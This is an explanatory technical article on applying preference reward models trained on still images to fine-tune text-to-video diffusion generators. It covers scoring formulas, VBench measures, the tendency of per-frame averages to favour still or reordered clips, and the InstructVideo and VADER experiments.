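# Do preference rewards learned on still images improve video generators?

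## What is an image-trained preference reward, and how is it applied to video?

A video generator is a machine-learning model that produces a short clip from a written description (text-to-video) or from a still picture, usually with a description (image-to-video). Developers first train it to imitate a very large collection of internet videos. *Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients* (Prabhudesai, Mendonca and colleagues, 2024) attributes dull colours, poor camera angles and a loose match between text and video to the uneven quality of such collections. Developers often address these problems with a second round of training, called reward fine-tuning. A separate model, the reward model, scores each output as a stand-in for human taste, and the developers adjust the generator so that its outputs score higher. The generator before this second round is called the base model.

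Reward models learn from people's judgements, which are easier to collect for still images than for videos. A clip takes longer to generate and watch, and more memory to score. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) considered a large set of video judgements too expensive to collect, so in *InstructVideo* they applied a reward model trained on still images to the frames of generated clips. They assumed that preferences about images should carry over to videos, with the brief justification that videos are a natural extension of images. Everything else here depends on that assumption.

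An image reward is a model that learns from judgements of still images and gives an image a score. A video reward learns from judgements of clips and scores a whole clip.

### From noise to frames

Most recent video generators are diffusion models. In training, the developers take a real video $x$ and mix it with random noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is noise of the same size as the video, $t$ is the noise level, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.25, for example, the mixture is 0.5 parts video and 0.87 parts noise. The network receives the mixture, the noise level and the caption, and it has to estimate the noise. After enough clips it can do this at every level, and that ability is all that generation needs:

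1. The sampler draws pure noise in the shape of an entire clip.
2. The network, given the prompt, estimates how much of the current clip is noise.
3. The sampler removes part of that estimate, which leaves a slightly cleaner clip.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, typically 20 to 50 times.

In the standard design, the model generates all the frames together, and layers that mix information across time keep them consistent. The early denoising steps set the clip's coarse structure, and the later ones refine its detail. To save computation, the network usually works on a compressed version of the video, called the latent, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. ModelScopeT2V, the base model that Yuan and colleagues used, makes 16 frames of 256 by 256 pixels. Its encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, so the network denoises 16 grids of 32 by 32.

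An image-to-video model goes through the same steps, but at each one it receives an encoded still picture along with the noise. Prabhudesai and colleagues used one such model, Stable Video Diffusion, to make clips three times the usual length by feeding in the last frame of each clip as the start of the next. The input picture already determines much of what an image reward measures (the subject, composition and colours), so the generator mostly has to add movement.

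### Learning a score from human choices

The usual raw material is a pairwise choice. An annotator looks at two images made from the same prompt $c$ and picks the better one. The reward model gives the images scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, and the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, turns the difference into a probability:

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

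Suppose the scores are 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives the first image a 73% chance of being preferred. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator picked the first image, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator picked the second, the loss is 1.31, and the weights shift to bring the two scores closer together or reverse them.

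Only the difference between the two scores matters. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%, so the scale has no natural zero. Both images in a pair come from the same prompt, so this training does not tie the scores for one prompt to those for another. For example, a clip of a snail may score lower than a clip of a sunset without being worse.

The alternative is to train a model to predict the ratings people give to individual images. The best-known example is the LAION aesthetic predictor, which Schuhmann (2022) built in *LAION-AESTHETICS* to pick out attractive pictures from a huge web collection. Raters scored how much they liked each image from 1 to 10. The predictor applies a linear formula to the output of CLIP, a network that represents images and texts as vectors so that matching ones lie close together. Schuhmann's team also tried larger models, some with lower prediction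 error, but kept the linear one because its rankings looked best to them. The predictor never receives the prompt, so it can't lower an attractive image's score for failing to match the prompt.

### The image rewards in common use

Four other image rewards recur in work on video, and all four take the prompt into account. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired annotators through a professional firm to rate each image for its match to the text, its fidelity and its harmlessness, and then to rank four to nine images per prompt. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a free web application in which people generated images for their own purposes and clicked on the one they preferred. The resulting reward is PickScore. In *Human Preference Score v2*, which introduced HPSv2, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) employed 57 contractors, widened the range of pictures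 to nine generators plus real photographs, and had ChatGPT remove fashionable style words from the prompts. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) added newer generators and high-quality photographs, and replaced the CLIP backbone with a much larger vision-language model. They had 9 to 19 people judge each pair, except for those drawn from Midjourney users' own selections. HPSv3 also outputs an uncertainty with each score, so that pairs on which annotators may have erred affect the weights less.

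| Image reward | Human judgements | Built on | Receives the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor (2022) | Ratings from 1 to 10: 176,000 image-rating pairs for generated images, plus ratings for 15,000 logo images and most of 250,000 photographs | CLIP | No |
| ImageReward (2023) | 136,892 compared pairs over 8,878 prompts | BLIP | Yes |
| PickScore (2023) | 583,747 training choices over 37,523 prompts | CLIP | Yes |
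| HPSv2 (2023) | 798,090 choices over about 434,000 images | CLIP | Yes |
| HPSv3 (2025) | 1.17 million choices over 1.08 million images | Qwen2-VL | Yes |

On held-out choices from the web application, PickScore agreed with the user 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for human experts. The LAION predictor scored 56.8%, the same as random guessing, which is above one half because of how the measure credits ties. The experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers and didn't know what the original user wanted, so the comparison somewhat favors PickScore. Xu and colleagues found that two of their trained annotators agreed on about 65% of pairs. In the HPSv2 data, agreement ranged from 62% for images from closely matched generators to 93% for images from very unequal ones. An accuracy in the high sixties may therefore be about as good as a second person's.

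Kirstain and colleagues also noticed that the images PickScore ranked highest were often prettier than those plain CLIP ranked highest, but sometimes less faithful to the prompt. None of the five training sets includes frames from generated videos. Ma and colleagues worry that rewards trained on images from older generators may score images from newer ones inaccurately, and frames from generated videos differ even more from the training images.

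### From one image to a clip

To score a video, developers run the image reward on several frames and combine the results. The usual combination is the mean. For a clip $v$ with sampled frames $f_1,\dots,f_K$ and prompt $c$:

$$R(v,c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r(f_k, c)$$

To compute this per-frame reward, Yuan and colleagues divided each 16-frame clip into four segments and drew one frame at random from each, so $K$ was 4. Prabhudesai and colleagues wrote the reward as a sum, which ranks clips of equal length in the same order, and also decoded only a random subset of frames to save memory. The formula doesn't compare frames with one another, so a clip that repeats a single good frame can score as high as one that moves.

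Once a clip has a score, there are four things to do with it.

The most direct method is to back-propagate the reward's gradient. An image reward is a neural network, so its gradient shows how each pixel should change to raise the score. The same calculation continues back through the decoder and the denoising steps to the generator's weights. Doing this through every step takes a lot of memory. Xu and colleagues, working on images, ran most of the 40 denoising steps without tracking gradients, stopped at a random step among the last ten, had the model predict the finished image from there, and back-propagated the reward through that one prediction. They chose late steps because ImageReward scores were uniformly low up to step 15 and only separated good images from bad ones after about step 30. Both video teams back-propagated through only the final step in most of their work. Prabhudesai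 and colleagues, whose training took about 12 hours on two graphics cards, also shortened the gradient to avoid over-optimising the reward. Since late steps mostly refine detail, a gradient confined to them presumably affects texture and colour more than how the action unfolds.

Policy-gradient training treats the reward as a black box that returns one number per clip. The generator makes some clips, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring ones more probable. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning in Vision*, describe the variant called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of outputs for one prompt and measures each against the others:

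$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Four clips that score 0.20, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.28 receive advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training pushes the generator towards the fourth clip and away from the first, while a penalty keeps it near a frozen reference model. Because the calculation divides by the scores' standard deviation, the advantages would be the same if the gaps were a hundred times smaller. A difference that is only noise in the reward can therefore affect training as much as a real one.

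Methods that treat the reward as a black box don't need it to be differentiable, but they receive only one number for the whole video, while a gradient carries separate information for every pixel of every frame. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained both ways for 100 steps at increasing resolutions and found that the gradient method's lead in reward grew with resolution. This comparison measures how fast each method raises the reward, so it doesn't show whether the videos got better.

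A third use is to manufacture preference pairs. The developer generates several clips for a prompt, scores them, labels a high scorer $w$ the winner and a low scorer $l$ the loser, and trains with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which people designed for human choices. Its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(w\mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(w\mid c)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(l\mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(l\mid c)}\right]\right)$$

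where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in Bradley-Terry, $\pi_\theta$ is the generator in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the base model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the comparison. The loss falls when the generator raises the winner's probability, relative to the base model, by more than the loser's. A diffusion model does not supply these probabilities directly, so in practice developers substitute a measure of how well the network denoises each clip. The reward's only role here is to decide who won, and the size of the margin drops out unless the developer uses it to filter the pairs.

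Finally, a reward can be applied at generation time, without changing the generator's weights. The simplest method is to generate many samples and keep the best, as Xu and colleagues did with the top image out of 64. In a test by Kirstain and colleagues, raters preferred the image PickScore selected to the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time, and to the aesthetic predictor's selection 85.1% of the time. Ma and colleagues used HPSv3 first to choose the best generator for a prompt, then to choose among that generator's images over several rounds. A related method uses the reward's gradient to adjust a single sample during denoising. All of these methods require extra computation for every clip, which adds up quickly for video. Selection is safer in one respect, because it can only return something the base model would have produced anyway.

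### Two tests of transfer

Transfer is the extent to which a reward learned on images works for videos, and "works" can mean two things.

One way to test how well a reward ranks videos is to show people two clips made from the same prompt, ask which is better, and count how often the reward gives their choice the higher score. The result depends heavily on which pairs are used. An image reward can do well without any information about movement when the clips differ mainly in sharpness and composition, but it has little basis for ranking clips that look equally good when paused and differ in how they move.

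The other test is to fine-tune a generator on the reward, then check whether people prefer the new clips to the base model's, or whether the new clips score better on measures independent of that reward. A rise in the training reward itself does not count, because fine-tuning optimises it directly. The rise can come from reward hacking, in which the score goes up through changes that leave the videos no better or make them worse.

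A reward's accuracy at ranking videos is weak evidence that it will improve a generator. Accuracy is measured on clips from existing generators, but optimisation pushes a generator towards clips unlike those, where the reward may be badly wrong. A reward that ranks whole videos poorly might still improve a generator if training on it sharpens the frames and preserves the base model's motion.

### The VBench measures and the frozen clip

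Studies of reward fine-tuning rely heavily on *VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that scores video quality on 16 separate dimensions. Five of them matter most here. The last column of the table, derived from their definitions, gives the score a generator would get if every clip it made were a single image held still.

| Measure | How VBench computes it | Frozen clips |
|---|---|---|
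| Dynamic degree | A network called RAFT estimates optical flow, the displacement of each pixel between consecutive frames. If the average of the largest 5% passes a threshold, the clip counts as dynamic. The score is the share of dynamic clips. | 0% |
| Motion smoothness | Every second frame is dropped and an interpolation network fills the gaps. The smaller the pixel error, the higher the score. | Close to 100% |
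| Subject consistency | Similarity of each frame's DINO features (a numerical description of the subject's appearance) to those of the first frame and the previous frame. | 100% |
| Aesthetic quality | The LAION aesthetic predictor's mean score over the frames. | The score of the one image |
| Imaging quality | Mean score over the frames from MUSIQ, a predictor of distortions such as blur, noise and over-exposure. | The score of the one image |

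The perfect mark for consistency is easy to verify. With $d_t$ for the feature vector of frame $t$, scaled to length 1, the measure is

$$S = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\tfrac12\big(d_1\cdot d_t + d_{t-1}\cdot d_t\big)$$

If all frames are the same, every product is 1, and so is the average. The smoothness score is also about 100%, because a good interpolator puts a matching frame between two identical ones, leaving almost no pixel error. For image-to-video models, VBench also compares the generated subject with the input picture, and *Improving Motion in Image-to-Video Models via Adaptive Low-Pass Guidance* (2025) uses this check alongside dynamic degree. A clip that only repeats the input picture would score near the top on this check too.

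Huang and colleagues introduced dynamic degree because some generators made static clips even when the prompt described movement, which gave them an unfair advantage on the other temporal measures. In their first results, the four generators tested ranked in exactly the opposite order on dynamic degree as on subject consistency and smoothness. VideoCrafter had the highest dynamic degree (89.7%) and the lowest consistency (86.2%) and smoothness (91.8%), while CogVideo had the lowest dynamic degree (42.2%) and the highest consistency (92.2%) and smoothness (96.5%).

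Models tend to show this trade-off, but a good enough model can avoid it. *HorizonFlow* (2026) reports scores for seven variants of the generator Wan2.1-1.3B, and the variant with the most dynamic clips (90.3%) also has the highest subject consistency (96.7%). Smoothness scores have become hard to interpret, since they range only from 97.5% to 98.9% across the seven variants, while dynamic degree ranges from 69% to 90%.

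So a gain in smoothness or consistency after reward fine-tuning means little on its own, because dynamic degree may have fallen at the same time. If it did, the clips may be steadier only because less happens in them, a change known as motion loss. *WorldArena* (2026), a benchmark for models that simulate environments for robots, corrects for this in its score. It lowers a clip's subject consistency in proportion to how far movement falls below a set threshold, so a frozen clip drops from 100% to zero.

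VBench's aesthetic quality, one of the two frame-quality measures, is itself a per-frame reward because it averages the LAION predictor's score over frames. A generator fine-tuned on that predictor should therefore improve on this measure almost by construction, so the gain is not evidence of transfer.

Dynamic degree counts camera movement as well as object movement, and it does not measure whether either looks natural. *Frequency-Step Cache* (2026) points out that it is also coarse, because it classes each clip only as dynamic or not. A generator could lose half its movement and keep its score if its clips stayed above the threshold. That paper instead uses the underlying flow magnitude, which would fall. *HorizonFlow* adds that neither dynamic degree nor smoothness measures how movement is spread over neighbouring frames, so a clip that advances in small regular jerks can score well on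 both.

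## What can a frame-by-frame score not see?

A per-frame reward scores each frame separately and averages the results, so it never compares one frame with another. Suppose a four-frame clip shows a dog jumping for a ball, and an image reward gives the frames 0.24, 0.30, 0.27 and 0.23, for a mean of 0.26. The table compares this clip with four others.

| Clip | Frame scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.24, 0.30, 0.27, 0.23 | 0.26 |
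| Same frames in reverse | 0.23, 0.27, 0.30, 0.24 | 0.26 |
| First frame repeated | 0.24, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Second frame repeated | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Third frame replaced by a different dog that also scores 0.27 | 0.24, 0.30, 0.27, 0.23 | 0.26 |

Most viewers would presumably put the original first. The mean ranks it level with two of the spoiled clips and below a still picture.

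### Frames in any order

Let $s$ be any reordering of the frames. Then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r(f_{s(k)},c)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r(f_k,c)$$

because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The reversed clip, in which the dog lands before it jumps, therefore scores 0.26 like the original. For the same reason, a per-frame reward can't check whether events happen in the order a prompt describes.

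In practice developers often score only some of the frames, and shuffling a clip can change which ones. For *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 generated clips with a lot of movement, cut each into six segments, and rearranged the segments so that none stayed in place. Human raters preferred the motion of the original in all 45 pairs they judged. PickScore, run on six frames per clip, gave the original the higher score in 45.0% of the 1,000 pairs, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. PickScore scores each frame independently, so the shortfall presumably comes from which six frames the test happened to pick, and not from any sensitivity to order.

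### The best frame, repeated

An average can't exceed its largest term:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r(f_k,c)\;\le\;\max_k\, r(f_k,c)$$

A clip that repeats its best frame scores at least as high as the original, and the two scores are equal only when all the original's frames score the same. In the example, repeating the best frame raises the score by 0.04.

By the same reasoning, a still video is always among the highest-scoring videos a generator could make for a prompt. If the best possible image for the prompt scores $m$, no clip can average more than $m$, and a clip that shows only that image averages exactly $m$. A moving clip can match it only if every frame also scores $m$.

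Freezing a clip can also lower its score. The dog clip drops to 0.24 when frozen at its first frame. *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about image rewards in video editing, because repeating the first frame reproduces that frame's score, which may be above or below the clip's mean. Freezing raises the score only when the repeated frame scores above that mean.

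Another *IsoVRBench* test, which froze clips only partially, gave a similar result. The researchers kept 8 to 12 frames of each clip and held each one until the next, which turned smooth movement into visible jumps. PickScore scored the smooth original higher in 54.2% of pairs, while people agreed with the intended preference in 93%.

### Changes of texture and identity

Each frame is scored separately, so replacing one with an unrelated picture that has the same score wouldn't change the mean. Suppose a brown dog and a white dog each score 0.30 in some pose. A clip that alternates between them many times a second also scores 0.30, the same as the best still clip from the example, so a per-frame reward doesn't favour stillness over flicker.

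The gradient has the same limitation. For frame $k$ it is

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial f_k}=\frac{1}{K}\,\frac{\partial r(f_k,c)}{\partial f_k}$$

and no other frame appears on the right-hand side. The correction that frame 3 receives would be identical whether frame 2 showed the same dog, a different dog or a bicycle. Prabhudesai and colleagues recognised that their frames could become identical or incoherent for this reason, though they report that neither happened.

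A measure of coherence must use at least two frames at once. The survey *Video Diffusion Models* (2024) describes two common CLIP-based measures. One averages each frame's similarity to the prompt, so it has the same structure as a per-frame reward. The other averages the similarity between neighbouring frames and would detect the alternating dogs.

A better image reward would not remove the problem, because even people can miss bad motion when they see only single frames. Li, He and colleagues kept 8 or 12 frames of a clip and had the generator fill in new movement between them. When raters compared the visual quality of whole videos, they preferred the original in 17 of the 20 pairs where they had a preference, but when they compared corresponding single frames, they preferred it in none of 17. Of another 45 frame pairs, taken where the two clips differed most, the raters called 41 equal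 and split three to one on the rest.

PickScore nevertheless scored the original higher for 68.3% of these regenerated clips, well above chance. Bad movement often leaves marks that an image reward can detect in individual frames, such as a smeared paw or a leg that merges with the background. The difference in denoising steps, 30 for the new segments and 50 for the originals, may also explain part of the result. Still, the test shows that an image reward can sometimes tell good motion from bad indirectly, though it misses faults that lie only in how the frames follow one another.

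### Indifference to motion and a penalty on it

A score is indifferent to motion if, other things being equal, the amount of movement doesn't affect it, and it penalises motion if less movement raises it. A penalty pushes training towards less motion. If a slightly slower dog scores slightly higher, each update can slow the dog a little more. An indifferent score doesn't push motion in either direction, so any change in motion must have another cause.

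Freezing the example clip at a randomly chosen frame leaves its expected average score unchanged at (0.24 + 0.30 + 0.27 + 0.23)/4, or 0.26. A measure that compares neighbouring frames can instead reward reduced motion. Li, Gao and colleagues took edited videos and made three versions of each with less motion, one that held every second frame, one that held every fourth, and one that repeated the first frame throughout. A consistency measure based on DINO features rose from 0.869 for the original edits to 0.919, 0.950 and 1.000, and a version with reduced motion scored highest every time.

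The same researchers tested a composite score that combined such temporal terms with two measures of appearance, match to the text and similarity to the source video. The composite ranked a reduced-motion version first in 97% of cases, compared with 62% without the temporal terms. Three of the four candidates had reduced motion, so picking at random would have given 75%, and 62% shows no general preference for stillness. On a second set of edits, the figure without the temporal terms was 83%. These appearance measures are not preference rewards, and the researchers did not test PickScore or related models this way, but the contrast is what one would expect from the algebra.

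*Stream4D* (2026) contrasts two ways of scoring a video by reconstructing the scene in three dimensions. A reconstruction that assumes a static scene penalizes motion because moving objects don't fit it. A reconstruction that allows the scene to change over time doesn't penalize motion directly, but clips with little motion still score slightly higher because they are slightly easier to reconstruct.

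A per-frame reward could also penalize motion because of how it changes individual frames. A fast-moving dog may be blurred, half hidden behind a fence, or caught in an ungainly pose. If an image reward gives such frames low scores, a generator can raise its mean score by making the dog move less. A test for this penalty would have to compare clips generated with different amounts of movement, or score the same subject with and without the effects of motion. Holding the frames of a finished clip would not reveal the penalty, because the held frames keep their blur.

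There is little evidence that image rewards penalise these effects. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, lightened and darkened the skin in 210 photographs of real faces and scored the results with four image rewards. On average, the LAION aesthetic predictor and PickScore rated the unaltered photographs above both the lighter and the darker versions, while HPSv2 and ImageReward did not. This is at most a hint that some image rewards penalise departures from a natural-looking photograph and that others may not, because changing lightness is different from adding motion blur.

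Asking for blur in the prompt may not help. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, generated images from prompts that asked for ugly or degraded results, then used HPSv3 to score the images against those same prompts. For one prompt that asked for rough smudges and broken-looking objects, an image with those flaws scored 6.50 and a clean image scored 10.43. These tests don't isolate motion blur, and there seem to be no comparable tests of occlusion or mid-action poses.

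There is better evidence for a different penalty, which comes from the prompt. Each frame has to match the whole caption, but a caption that describes an event fits some moments better than others. Before the dog jumps, "a dog catches a ball" describes the frame poorly. The Meituan LongCat team had this problem with HPSv3. According to the *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025), changes in content over time lowered some frames' scores, so the team measured the match to the caption on only the top 30% of frames. In the four-frame example, counting only the best frame would give the original clip 0.30, and freezing the clip would not raise that score.

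*Reward-Forcing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that motion fell by more than ten points when ImageReward scored random frames instead of only the last one. The paper attributes this to ImageReward not accounting for continuity between frames. That explains why the reward did not prevent the fall, but not why motion fell rather than rose. Something must also have favoured stillness. It could be a penalty within ImageReward, or the generator may produce cleaner frames when less is moving.

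### Why training may stop short of a still video

Only experiments can show what training does, because the algebra is limited to what the reward permits. Several features of training make a completely still video less likely than the algebra suggests.

The most important protection is probably that training starts from a pretrained generator, which already produces moving, mostly coherent clips. Fine-tuning adjusts its weights step by step instead of searching through all possible videos. Freezing the example clip can add at most 0.04 to its score. Improving every frame by 0.04 adds the same amount while keeping the movement, and further improvement can raise the score more. The layers that link frames also make flicker less likely, because a change to the generator's weights tends to alter the whole clip together. These protections are weaker under GRPO, whose rescaling can turn even a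 tiny advantage for the stillest clip in a group into a strong training signal.

Many developers also add a penalty for leaving the base model. The usual one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The generator then maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, and the best possible solution is

$$\pi^*(v\mid c)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid c)\,e^{R(v,c)/\beta}$$

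The reward makes still clips more common in proportion to how common they were in the base model. Suppose the base model makes one still clip for every 1,000 moving ones, and still clips score 0.30 while moving ones score 0.26. At $\beta=0.01$, the reward multiplies the ratio of still to moving clips by $e^{4}$, or about 55, which leaves roughly one still clip for every 18 moving ones. Halving the penalty to $\beta=0.005$ raises the factor to $e^{8}$, or about 2,981, and still clips then outnumber moving ones about three to one.

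Shekhar and Zhang (2025) found a similar turning point for image generators in *ROCM*. As they reduced $\beta$, results improved at first, but then actual preference peaked and began to fall. The reference model also matters. When Li, He and colleagues trained a video generator, they replaced the reference with a more recent version every 10 steps, or about 30 times over 300 steps. The penalty therefore limits how fast the generator can change more than how far it can go.

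Developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts how a model's weights can change. They keep the original weight matrix fixed and train two thin matrices whose product they add to it. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank-8 update has 16,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. Prabhudesai and colleagues used LoRA to save memory, but it also limited how their generator could change. Their short training and single-step gradients limited the change further.

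These restrictions don't guarantee that motion survives. Li, Gao and colleagues used rank-8 updates and sent the gradient through only the last denoising step, much like Prabhudesai and colleagues. With their composite score, whose temporal terms favour stillness, motion in the video editor UniVideo still fell by 61% on clips that had real movement to begin with. The sample was small, since their significance test implies six source videos. When they used the same score to pick the best of several ordinary outputs, without changing the generator, they saw no comparable loss. When they used it to fine-tune another generator, CogVideoX-2b, on eight source videos, motion rose by 19%. A score that clearly favours still clips can therefore have opposite effects on two generators, so we can't predict from the algebra alone what a score indifferent to motion will do.

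## What did the first experiments with image rewards improve?

The first two teams to fine-tune video generators on image rewards reported different effects on motion. Yuan and colleagues, who released InstructVideo in December 2023, found that motion deteriorated unless they made the reward sparser and weaker. Prabhudesai and colleagues, who released a method called VADER in July 2024, reported no such damage. Both teams used generators far behind current ones. Those generators' most obvious faults were blurry textures, dull colours and missing objects, which are all visible in a single frame, so image rewards had a lot of room to improve the videos.

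### How InstructVideo protected motion

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned ModelScopeT2V with HPSv2 as the reward. Generating every training clip from pure noise would have been slow, so they started from real videos. They took roughly 900 captioned clips from the generator's training data, about 20 for each of 45 animal species, and mixed each clip with noise. The generator then ran 12 denoising steps instead of the full 20, HPSv2 scored the result, and they backpropagated the gradient through only the last step. They trained a rank-4 LoRA with 1.58 million parameters, about 0.1% of the generator's size.

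Starting from real videos probably helped to preserve motion. The early denoising steps set a clip's coarse structure, and here a real video supplied much of it, so during training the reward could change little about how an animal moved. This protects motion only partly, because the generator uses the same fine-tuned weights for the early steps when it later makes a clip from scratch.

It wasn't enough in any case. When the team scored frames densely, the clips' motion lost its continuity. Their remedy was to divide the $F$ frames of a clip into $S$ equal segments and draw one frame at random from each. With frames numbered from 0, the frame drawn from segment $i$ is

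$$g(i)\sim\text{Uniform}\left\{(i-1)\tfrac{F}{S},\;\dots,\;i\tfrac{F}{S}-1\right\}$$

and the reward is the mean score of the drawn frames. On average, this equals the mean over all 16 frames, because every frame has the same chance of selection. Segment sampling therefore doesn't change which clips score best in the long run. It changes the course of training, since each update corrects only four frames, and a different four each time. Yuan and colleagues believe that overly dense or strong reward signals make generation collapse, which would explain why sparser scoring helped.

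With equal weights, the clips still showed twitching shapes and jittering colours. The team attributed these to pushing every frame's score equally high, although scores naturally vary over a clip. They therefore weighted the frames by their distance from the middle:

$$R=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} w_{g(i)}\,r(f_{g(i)},c),\qquad w_k=e^{-\lambda\,|k-F/2|}$$

The decay rate $\lambda$ was 1. For 16 frames and four segments, the formula gives these weights:

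| Segment | Frames | Weights | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 3 | 0.0003, 0.0009, 0.002, 0.007 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 4 to 7 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.14, 0.37 | 26.4% |
| 3 | 8 to 11 | 1, 0.37, 0.14, 0.05 | 71.8% |
| 4 | 12 to 15 | 0.02, 0.007, 0.002, 0.0009 | 1.3% |

Frame 8 has 46% of the weight, and frames 6 to 10 together have 93%. The outer eight frames share less than 2%, so the reward depends almost entirely on a few frames in the middle.

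Centre weighting greatly reduces the penalty for movement. If a dog runs through awkward poses at the beginning and end of a clip, and the scores of the outer eight frames drop by 0.10, the clip's mean score falls by 0.05 under equal weights. Under the centre weights, rescaled to sum to one, it falls by less than 0.002. Repeating the best frame still gives the highest possible score, by the still-video argument, but it raises the score far less than under equal weights.

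The weighting also weakens the reward overall. These weights average 0.135, compared with 1 for equal weights, so the typical gradient is about a seventh as strong unless the optimiser rescales it. The strength also varies about twentyfold between updates, depending on which frames are sampled. The improvement in coherence might therefore come from the emphasis on the middle or from the weaker reward. A test of equal weights at a seventh of the strength would have separated the two explanations.

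Other values of $\lambda$ don't settle the question, because they change both the outer frames' share of the weight and the average weight. At 0.5, the outer eight frames have about 12% of the weight, and the average weight nearly doubles. Reward scores fell steeply at this setting, and when they recovered, the clips looked worse. In their supplement, Yuan and colleagues report that training became very slow at the opposite extreme, where only the central frame counts. If the sampling stayed random, that frame came up in only one update in four, which would explain part of the slowness.

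When they also removed the segment sampling and the centre weighting, the reward rose faster at first, but then faltered and never recovered. The team attributes this to a generator's spatial and temporal weights being intertwined, so that badly damaged motion eventually spoils the individual frames too. An image reward can thus detect a severe collapse in motion, but only after it has damaged the frames.

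### What changed in the clips

The main results are HPSv2 scores, averaged here over clips for three kinds of prompt. DDPO is a policy-gradient method, and DRaFT back-propagates the reward through the last denoising step of a clip that starts from pure noise. Yuan and colleagues applied the segment sampling and centre weighting from their own method to both.

| Generator | Animals used in fine-tuning | New animals | Other subjects |
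|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScopeT2V, 20 steps | 0.2506 | 0.2502 | 0.2557 |
| ModelScopeT2V, 50 steps | 0.2542 | 0.2541 | 0.2610 |
| DDPO, 20 steps | 0.2511 | 0.2524 | 0.2564 |
| DRaFT, 20 steps | 0.2584 | 0.2561 | 0.2644 |
| InstructVideo, 20 steps | 0.2717 | 0.2645 | 0.2682 |

InstructVideo raised the score by 0.0211 for animals in the fine-tuning set, 0.0143 for new animals and 0.0125 for non-animal subjects, so about 60% of the gain carried over to non-animal prompts. Part of that improvement was possible without fine-tuning, since running the base model for 50 steps instead of 20 raised its score on non-animal subjects by 0.0053.

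HPSv2 was also the training reward, so these scores mostly show that the optimisation worked and extended to new prompts.

The results also suggest how the change spread through a clip. The evaluation used the first frame of each segment (frames 0, 4, 8 and 12), but only frame 8 had received much reward in training. If only frame 8 had improved, its score would have had to rise by about 0.084 to produce the average gain of 0.0211. More likely, all four frames improved together because they share the generator's weights. Methods that reward only a clip's last frame depend on the same effect.

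Yuan and colleagues report clearer structure, more appealing colours, finer texture and a better match to the prompt. The watermarks that the model had picked up from stock footage in its training data also faded. When the team used ImageReward instead, structure and colour again improved, but the clips took on a different style.

One example concerns motion more directly. In the base model's clip of a walking dog, a sudden movement blurs one frame and the face is unclear in another. Both faults disappear during fine-tuning. The dog might now move more coherently, or it might just move less. Either change would sharpen the frame, and HPSv2 would probably reward both.

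For independent evidence, two people with research experience in generative models compared clips from InstructVideo and its base model for 100 prompts. On quality, they preferred InstructVideo in 75.5% of judgements and the base model in 9.0%, and called the rest ties. On how well the clips matched the text, they preferred InstructVideo in 28.5% and the base model in 14.5%, and called 57% ties. Excluding ties, they preferred InstructVideo in 89% of the quality judgements and 66% of the text judgements.

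Two raters are too few to represent viewers in general, but a lead this large on quality is unlikely to be chance. It's harder to tell what produced the lead, because the quality question combined visual appeal, texture and detail with smoothness and consistency over time. A much sharper clip could win even if its movement was slightly worse. The text question likewise combined objects, attributes, relationships and motion.

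The result also depends on when training stopped. Yuan and colleagues chose 20,000 steps because quality could decline after that while the reward kept rising, which is known as reward hacking. At eight clips per step, the generator trained on 160,000 clips, reworking each of the 900 source videos about 180 times.

*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) later showed what such over-optimisation can look like in a much narrower test, which fine-tuned a generator on a single prompt for 100 steps. With PickScore as the reward, the clips changed markedly in style or became visibly distorted, and they still matched the text poorly. The same thing happened with VideoAlign, a video reward, so the problem isn't limited to image rewards. Training on one prompt makes overfitting easy, and the published comparison uses only a few examples.

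### VADER and a cheaper gradient

Prabhudesai and colleagues wanted a method that needed no source videos. VADER generates each text-to-video training clip from pure noise, scores it, and sends the reward's gradient back to the generator. The cost comes from the number of denoising steps. Every step uses the same weights $\theta$, so the full gradient is a sum over steps:

$$\frac{dR}{d\theta}=\sum_{t}\frac{dR}{dx_t}\,\frac{\partial x_t}{\partial\theta}$$

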